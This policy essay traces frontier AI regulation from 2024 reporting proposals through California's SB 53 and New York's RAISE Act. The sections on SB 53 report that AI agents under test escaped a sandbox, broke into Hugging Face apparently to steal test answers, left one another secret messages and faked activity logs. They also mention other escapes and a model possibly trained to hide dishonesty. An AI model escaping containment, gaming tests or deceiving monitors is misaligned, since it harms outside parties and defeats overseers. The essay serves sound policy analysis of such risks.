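*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024) set out what developers should report about frontier models and to whom. Four of its ten authors had worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the proposal developed that paper's idea of giving regulators more information.

The public would see little of this information. Holt, the imaginary developer with ambiguous biological results, would describe its current and upcoming training runs only to the government. It would report its test results, safeguards and any near misses to the government, independent experts and other developers. The rival that launches in six weeks would receive these reports only if it reported on its own models too. Holt could leave its name off rivals' copies, although they might guess it from the tests.

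Kolt and colleagues saw that requiring companies to disclose test results could give them a reason to test less rigorously and expose them to lawsuits over what they admit. They suggested that a law could shield companies from liability arising from their reports while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Under a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

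The paper argues that a government without this information cannot choose sensible aims for regulation, let alone build the institutions to pursue them. It does not discuss licensing, but an agency that issued licences would need much the same information, so the proposal could lead to licensing or stand on its own.

In *From Principles to Rules* (July 2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues asked how specific the law should be. Two of the five authors had worked on the 2023 paper. A rule might forbid driving faster than 70 miles per hour, whereas a principle might require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and can encourage superficial compliance. The paper recommended starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, because safety practices were immature and there was no rigorous science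 of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Regulators would add rules as they learned what worked.

This would still be much stricter than a disclosure law. Holt might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing it. Officials might work permanently in Holt's offices, and they would have the power to make Holt change its practices if they thought it was violating a principle. Schuett and colleagues listed licences, safety cases and insurance as ways to enforce the requirements in advance. They took no position on which was best, but expected governments to need a combination.

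Neither paper gives up on licensing. *From Principles to Rules* is also hard to read as a concession to critics who feared concentrated power, because it recommends giving regulators "substantial discretion", which is what worried many of those critics. It mentions capture by industry only briefly. It also assumes that frontier developers can cope with vague requirements because they are worth billions, which would not help a newcomer. Its main reason for delaying detailed rules, given two months before the veto, was ignorance about which rules would work. Anderljung and colleagues had given the same reason in 2023, so this was more a change of emphasis than of belief.

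### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 and, after the veto, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, supported the bill. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which TIME published on 15 October, they wrote that they still disagreed about the bill but had found wide agreement on the state of AI.

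Ball and Kokotajlo argued that a few companies do most of the leading research and now rarely publish it, so the public cannot debate sensibly what to regulate, or whether to regulate at all. They warned that companies might even build world-changing systems that only they, and perhaps the top of the American government, know about. They called that imbalance of power "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government." Their case for imposing duties on companies thus rested on the same fear of concentrated power that critics of licensing had used to argue against a regulator.

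The first measure would require a company to tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, but not to explain how it achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Holt would have to disclose the capability while it was still developing its model, whereas SB 53 lets it wait until release day to publish its risk report. But the company's own safety plan would define what counted as a major capability, so Holt could define the term narrowly enough to exclude ambiguous results.

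Companies would also publish the document that describes how they want a model to behave, such as OpenAI's "model spec" or Anthropic's "constitution," so that users could tell intended behaviour from a fault. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo imagined everyone consulting AI systems that follow an agenda known only to the few people who wrote it, which he thought would be a terrifying concentration of power.

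The third measure would require companies to publish safety cases, redacted where necessary, but not to get a regulator's approval for them. Kokotajlo thought a company could make the safety case for a system like GPT-4 in one paragraph, by saying that the model was too weak to take over the world. He expected that as systems improved, outsiders would demand better answers, which the company's press office would have to get from its researchers. In other industries a safety case can be far more rigorous, and some people accused him of "safety washing" for using the term so loosely.

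Finally, they wanted whistleblower protections, with the text of SB 1047 as a starting point. Ball considered this essential because the proposal included no government audits, so officials would depend on employees to tell them when a company had broken its published plan.

Lawmakers could require all four measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily. Ball and Kokotajlo also argued that transparency had fewer downsides than other regulation and was more likely to win wide support.

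### What the two still disagreed about

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, because nobody could write good rules for such an uncertain period. He wanted private institutions to check on them, and compared these institutions to insurance, which merchants developed over centuries for risks such as lost ships. He feared that government officials would concentrate on making AI polite and neglect the serious dangers. He also argued that regulation would draw executives and officials into the same social circles and make the companies more likely to see themselves as instruments of American power.

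Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public. He distrusted the companies' judgement because competition rewards them for persuading themselves that the risks are small. He admitted that governments had botched many things, and said he favoured government oversight only because he saw no better option.

They also differed on how much room there was for error. Kokotajlo said SpaceX can let an uncrewed test rocket explode and learn from the failure, but has to be far more careful with astronauts on board. He thought AI companies could keep learning from failures until their systems approached human-level general intelligence, after which a single mistake might be irreversible. Ball's intuition was that companies could fix problems as they arose, but he said he did not know and that Kokotajlo had made the best case against this view.

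Kokotajlo said that if the government required only one thing, it should be transparency, because it "sets the stage for more competent weighty regulations or interventions later." Ball wanted the same measures because they would help self-government work. Two people could therefore sign the same proposal while hoping for opposite policies to follow, so support for the disclosure bills of 2025 is weak evidence of what a supporter thought of licensing.

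Kokotajlo's position also suggests that people could take concentrated power seriously without giving up on strong regulation. He worried that a company's leaders and the White House might jointly control a vast workforce of AI systems more completely than any dictator has controlled an army. That fear had made him more sympathetic to open-source AI, which he used to oppose, but it had not turned him against SB 1047 or government oversight.

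### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The argument for disclosing first and regulating later is that legislators know far less about AI models than the companies do, and even the companies are unsure which capabilities will appear and when. A detailed law might therefore require useless tests or cover the wrong models. A disclosure law is less likely to do damage if lawmakers have misjudged the danger, and what companies publish may show whether stronger rules are necessary and what they should require.

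Governor Newsom's expert group made the most influential version of this argument in California. He had asked for the group in September 2024, the month of the veto (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led it. They released a draft in March 2025 and, after public comments, the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June.

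The California Frontier AI Working Group recommended more public transparency, better third-party risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarised the aim as "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety with innovation.

The group counted simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that had already occurred, and rejected reading "evidence-based" as advice to wait until AI has hurt somebody. Its historical lessons came from the internet, consumer products and energy. Tobacco is the obvious case of a consumer product whose makers knew more about its dangers than they told the public. The group concluded from the early internet that early design choices matter and that opportunities to make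 policy do not last forever.

Ball developed the argument further with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They wrote that helping the public and policymakers understand the risks was arguably the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now. They used SB 1047 to show how easily a law can miss its target. OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly fell below the bill's training-compute threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models like it improve when given more computing power to work through a question, which the threshold did not measure.

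Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore wanted the law to cover companies instead of particular models, perhaps based on how much each company spends on AI research a year. This would also let regulators examine things that model tests can't reveal, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its own staff. They took no position on how strict the requirements should be, so a legislature could combine their approach with disclosure or with much stricter rules.

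On the same day, 7 July 2025, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, a proposal that it thought would suit the federal government, states or international bodies. The company said that agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods could take months to years and that the public needed "interim steps". Companies' disclosures could help lawmakers judge whether to regulate further. The proposal would also turn existing promises into law, so that companies could not stop publishing as their models became more powerful.

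Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require Holt to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to name an officer responsible for it. When Holt released the model, it would also have to publish a summary of its tests, their results and its safeguards. It could redact trade secrets and dangerous details if it briefly explained each omission. The attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but Holt would have 30 days to correct them. Such a grace period usually lets a company avoid a fine by fixing the problem, which works better for a missing document than for a dangerous model that customers are already using.

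Anthropic asked for less than Newsom's experts had recommended, with a framework that required neither incident reports nor third-party assessment. The company also said that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods become outdated within months. This is a fair objection to writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one to standards that an agency can update or to the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues had proposed for the same reason.

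### The risk that disclosure replaces action

A law that requires companies to disclose evidence does not oblige anyone to act on it. Under Anthropic's framework, as under SB 53, Holt could publish a frank report of its biological results and release the model the same day, unless its own plan forbade the release. Anthropic did not say which findings would justify further regulation, so a company could always respond to bad results by asking for more study. The history of tobacco supports the case for disclosure, but it also supports this worry, because governments were slow to restrict smoking even after the evidence of harm was public.

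Companies also produce most of the evidence. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." Even if a company reports its results honestly, a weak test can produce a reassuring report. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who examined OpenAI's published biological tests of o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

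Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, supported Ball and Kokotajlo's measures but doubted that companies would follow them in good faith. A company could stop writing a model spec and train its systems simply to earn high ratings from users, leaving it little to publish. It could also tell fewer employees about sensitive projects, so fewer would know enough to object. Labenz wanted the law to require outside testing during training. Kokotajlo agreed completely. Ball liked the idea of outside checks but wanted private bodies, such as the testing organisation METR, to do most of them.

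Transparency laws also carry a political risk, because legislators have limited time for AI and may feel that they have dealt with it after passing a popular law. Supporters sometimes encouraged this by presenting transparency as an alternative to regulation. Transformer called it "much lighter-touch than actual regulation," and Wildeford stressed that it did not tell companies what to do. A reader of the article replied that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked how companies could share dangerous findings without leaking them to rivals or hostile states.

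These objections are good reasons to ask for more than disclosure, but they do not show that governments would have acted faster without it. Congress had passed no frontier safety law, California's governor had just vetoed one, and companies were becoming less reliable about publishing safety information voluntarily. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, so for a while outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

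Disclosure is most likely to replace action when its supporters treat it as the final goal. Kokotajlo clearly did not treat it that way. Anthropic called its framework a "practical first step" but did not say what should follow. The evidence disclosure produces is also useful only if it arrives early enough for a legislature to respond, since a law that takes two years to pass will not help with a model that comes out in six weeks.

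### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, but only if they are free to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company gave him exit papers with a clause forbidding him to disparage it. The clause was secret. If he refused to sign, he stood to lose his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, which were worth millions of dollars and, as Labenz understood it, made up most of his wealth.

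Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to tell people about the clause. The public was angrier than he had expected. OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the equity. He later told The Cognitive Revolution that, as far as he could tell, the company's standard exit papers no longer restricted criticism.

Some people had advised him to sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would look terrible if it sued. He wanted to be legally in the clear, partly because he feared a lawsuit and partly because he wanted to obey the law. He thought many employees would take concerns to the government if the law allowed it and would otherwise stay silent. If he is right, legal protection can matter even when a company would probably never sue.

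On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

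They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned money because of it;
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

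The last was the most contentious, because an employee could decide alone that the other channels had failed. Ball and Kokotajlo were more cautious in a discussion that autumn. They wanted to protect people who took confidential information privately to the government, but not people who published it. Kokotajlo liked the idea of an anonymous hotline. He gave the example of a company that catches its model being dishonest, trains it until the dishonesty no longer shows, and cannot tell whether it has fixed the problem or taught the model to hide it. He wanted an employee who disagreed with the company's decision to be able to ask a government expert.

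Labenz said a company might get rid of likely whistleblowers before they knew anything important. Ball replied that perhaps 250 people really mattered at these companies, and he was betting that many of them had integrity and would be hard to replace. Kokotajlo thought the bet was worth making but agreed that the protections were "definitely not a total solution."

Anthropic's 2025 framework took a narrower approach. It would make it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its own safety plan. Existing whistleblower laws would then apply to an employee who exposed the lie, because the employee would be reporting a violation of the law. This partly addresses the letter's complaint that those laws don't cover unregulated risks, but it would not help an employee whose company honestly followed a bad plan.

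### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. In his office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he gave a reason that resembled Kokotajlo's experience, saying that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged current and former AI employees from speaking to the federal government, including Congress.

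The bill would forbid employers to punish people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." A vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A violation is a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because the definition includes such failures, the bill would protect someone who reports a danger that no law yet forbids, as the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted.

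According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior. If the company retaliated, the worker could get the job back and twice the lost pay. The bill offers more than Kokotajlo had asked for in the interview, where he cared mainly about protection from lawsuits and thought companies could remain free to fire whistleblowers. Under the bill, the biologist at Holt who believes that managers toned down the published results could go to the Justice Department without giving up her career, but she would get no similar protection for going to a newspaper.

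The bill drew support from people who agreed on little else about AI. Besides Grassley, its original sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. MeriTalk reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu would lead a companion bill in the House. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 whistleblower and AI groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written in favour of the bill.

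Hawley had proposed a licensing regime with Blumenthal in 2023, so his support for this bill did not mean he considered whistleblower protection sufficient. Opponents of licensing could also support the bill, because it gives officials no say over which models a company may build or release.

Despite broad support, the bill was still in committee in June 2026. The Senate had referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

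## California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 included protection for AI whistleblowers, which Grassley's bill, still pending in Congress, also proposed. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had not been required to report it.

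### How the bill grew and shrank

In early 2025 the bill contained only two ideas from SB 1047, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster CalCompute. Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure rules on 9 July, three weeks after Newsom's expert group published its final report. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as applying the group's "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies manage the risks and the government checks what they say.

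According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener narrowed the bill in September "to address opposition concerns," removing much of its verification. He dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and the independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would now send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing those summaries, and would have to report some kinds of incident only if harm resulted.

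Two of the September changes partly addressed the concentration objection. The heaviest duties now began at $500 million in annual revenue instead of $100 million, and the attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered. But the lower fine and the absence of an audit requirement also helped the largest companies. The committee did not say which opponents had asked for which changes.

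The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It had passed SB 1047, a far more demanding bill, by 30 to 9. The concessions therefore seem to have done more to win over the governor than the legislators.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor, though Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for the Action Fund, later became Encode's general counsel. Unions, civil society groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee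 cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September changes.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the law's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

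- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The ambiguous biological results of Holt, the imaginary developer, could meet this definition, since a novice with expert help might kill far more than 50 people. But the law excludes risks from information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models, so Holt might argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks. The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might count them as a million separate thefts. Falling share prices do not count as damage.

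### The duties, from training to release

The law applies to a developer of any revenue once it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a basic report when they release a model. The report covers things like the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, but it doesn't have to include test results.

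A developer above that revenue must also have a safety framework. It has to cover testing for severe risks, how the company protects unreleased weights, how it responds to incidents and how it uses its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also describe its approach to using outside assessors. Brookings summarised the law as requiring frameworks to include independent assessments, which goes further than the text. The committee understood such duties as explaining "whether and how" a company manages risk, so Holt could apparently comply by writing that it hires no outside assessors.

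Holt must also state in its release-day report how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety, but it has to explain each kind of redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. The ban on misleading statements does not cover statements Holt made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

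The public learns less about models that a company has not released. Suppose Holt's engineers use the new model for six months to build its successor. Holt would send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chose, a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The word "any" also weakens the duty, because a company that assesses less has less to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warned in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reporting duties like this encourage companies to skip assessments unless the law sets a minimum.

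The 15-day reporting rule covers four kinds of incident: deception by a model, theft or alteration of its weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials do not have to review these reports.

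SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect fewer people than their publicity suggested. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to late amendments. The provisions do require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their complaints. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* points out that older state law already protects every employee who reports a violation of any law, which now includes SB 53. The protections still exclude people who see a danger that breaks no rule and who are not employees or do not work in safety, such as a contractor who ran Holt's biological tests and found the results alarming.

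State agencies cannot change the law's scope on their own. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature then decides. The law also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of California's.

### What was left of SB 1047

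| Provision | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 FLOP, and over $100 million of computing | 10^26 FLOP; heaviest duties above $500 million of revenue | Kept, with a different money test |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Kept |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents without injuries | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Weakened |
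| Whistleblowers | Included contractors and unpaid advisers | Safety employees only | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updating the threshold | State agency and board | Advice to the legislature | Weakened |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No | Dropped |
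| Ability to shut the model down | Required before training | No | Dropped |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |

SB 53 dropped nearly every SB 1047 provision that could have made a developer change a dangerous model. Under SB 1047, Holt could have been liable for releasing its model without reasonable care even if its paperwork was perfect, whereas SB 53 created no such liability. Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The shutdown requirement was a less regrettable loss. Critics had called it technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

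SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in two respects. It lets California fine a company for failing to publish its framework, whereas SB 1047 would have penalised only violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It also requires a large developer to publish the results of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. SB 1047 would have let the developer send the attorney general a statement of compliance up to 30 days after release.

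### What its supporters said about its limits

The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel." It thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because the bill required only transparency and relied on his own experts' recommendations. Wiener later gave a similar account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, saying that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign." These remarks suggest that both regarded disclosure as the most they could get in 2025, though neither said that SB 1047 had asked for too much.

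The California Legislature wrote in the act that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care," but imposed no duty of due care. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough," according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group mainly objected that nobody would systematically check whether companies followed their frameworks, so the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

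### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put the model in that category, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have the safeguards in place.

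OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026) and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, experts told Fortune they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty.

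The February dispute shows what the law added and where it is weak. OpenAI had published a framework before California required one, so the Midas Project could have made the same comparison in 2024, but the state can now punish a company that breaks its commitments. The company still writes those commitments itself, and if courts read unclear wording in its favour, companies will have a reason to write vaguely. A lawyer advising Holt would probably replace "we will apply these safeguards" with a less definite commitment.

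SB 53 also allows companies to lower their safety standards, as long as they publish and justify the changes. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

### The Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software libraries from outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face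 stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against the four kinds of reportable incident. Three require serious harm, and this attack had injured nobody and cost relatively little. The fourth is deception, which counts only outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes evaluations like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion was narrower, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They could not tell from the information then public whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk.

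On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks much like deceiving a developer's monitors, so the findings strengthened the case for a compulsory report. Whether the attack met the condition about catastrophic risk would still have been open to argument.

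The attack showed that the rule on deception is circular. A company has to establish whether its model deceived it, and how much more dangerous the model has become, before it knows whether it must file a report, but officials want reports largely to learn those things. Arnold and Llerena proposed requiring companies to report any loss of control or theft of a model, even if no one was injured, and giving an agency the power to refine the rules and demand details.

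Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, since that bill did not require anyone to have been injured, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Calvin said that SB 1047 would also have made audits mandatory. METR and Redwood had investigated only because OpenAI allowed it, and they accepted its terms. Their investigation covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the security failures. An auditor that OpenAI was legally required to hire might have been better able to refuse such limits, though SB 1047's yearly audits might not have come in time.

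OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover the case of another OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It does not address biological weapons.

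### Enforcement and what the public learned

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme by February 2026 (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

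California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be weak evidence of how well SB 53 works. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes Bonta accusing OpenAI of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. SB 53 prescribes no safeguards, so a claim under it would have to rest on something else, such as a breach of OpenAI's own framework or a misleading statement about risk. California can also sue companies under older, more general laws.

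Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are obeying the rest of the law. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, at the August hearing. Incident reports are confidential, and even the versions that legislators and the governor see may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect. The first annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027.

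The public learned almost nothing about the Hugging Face attack through SB 53. Hugging Face reported the break-in, OpenAI chose to explain it, and METR and Redwood published findings on what they had permission to study. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and Reuters uncovered an earlier one in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local found that SB 53 had not covered any of these incidents either. The law's clearest contribution so far is that it gave the Midas Project a legal violation to allege, and OpenAI responded by admitting that part of its safety framework was unclear.

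The law's designers had hoped for more evidence than this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to learn enough about AI risks to write better policy. It calls the law "a critical first step" and says California must ensure that the government hears about serious incidents. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, so the approach is partly being judged by its own designers. The report still says SB 53 should not be the last word on regulating advanced AI.

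## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, when California's SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, a rule also found in SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to replace most of the bill with wording from SB 53.

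### The version of June 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. When Bores introduced it, he listed four things that AI companies should do: have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Legislators had dropped two of the four before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They removed the yearly third-party audit, and they cut the whistleblower protections because Bores's office thought New York's labour law already provided most of them.

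The remaining text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still much stricter than SB 53 would be. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Before release, a developer had to publish a safety plan, put "appropriate safeguards" in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

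A developer could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. As under the final SB 1047, Holt, the imaginary developer with ambiguous biological results, would not have needed permission to deploy. It would have had to judge the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued if she disagreed. The ban also covered most of Holt's own uses of the model, but not developing or testing it.

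Holt would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to give demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely, but nobody had to be hurt. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

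### What changed in December

On 9 December Hochul sent the bill back with the whole text crossed out and SB 53 nearly word for word in its place. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", where the governor signs the bill as passed and legislators then pass a second bill to change it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December and the agreed rewrite on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

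| | Passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million of revenue | As in California |
| Special rule for distilled models | Yes, above $5 million of computing | No | No |
| Duty to use appropriate safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
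| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No |
| New office that can write rules | No | No | Yes |

The change from spending to revenue matters most for a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold little. If it had spent $150 million training a frontier model, the June bill would have applied in full. Under the final act, it would only have to publish a basic report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

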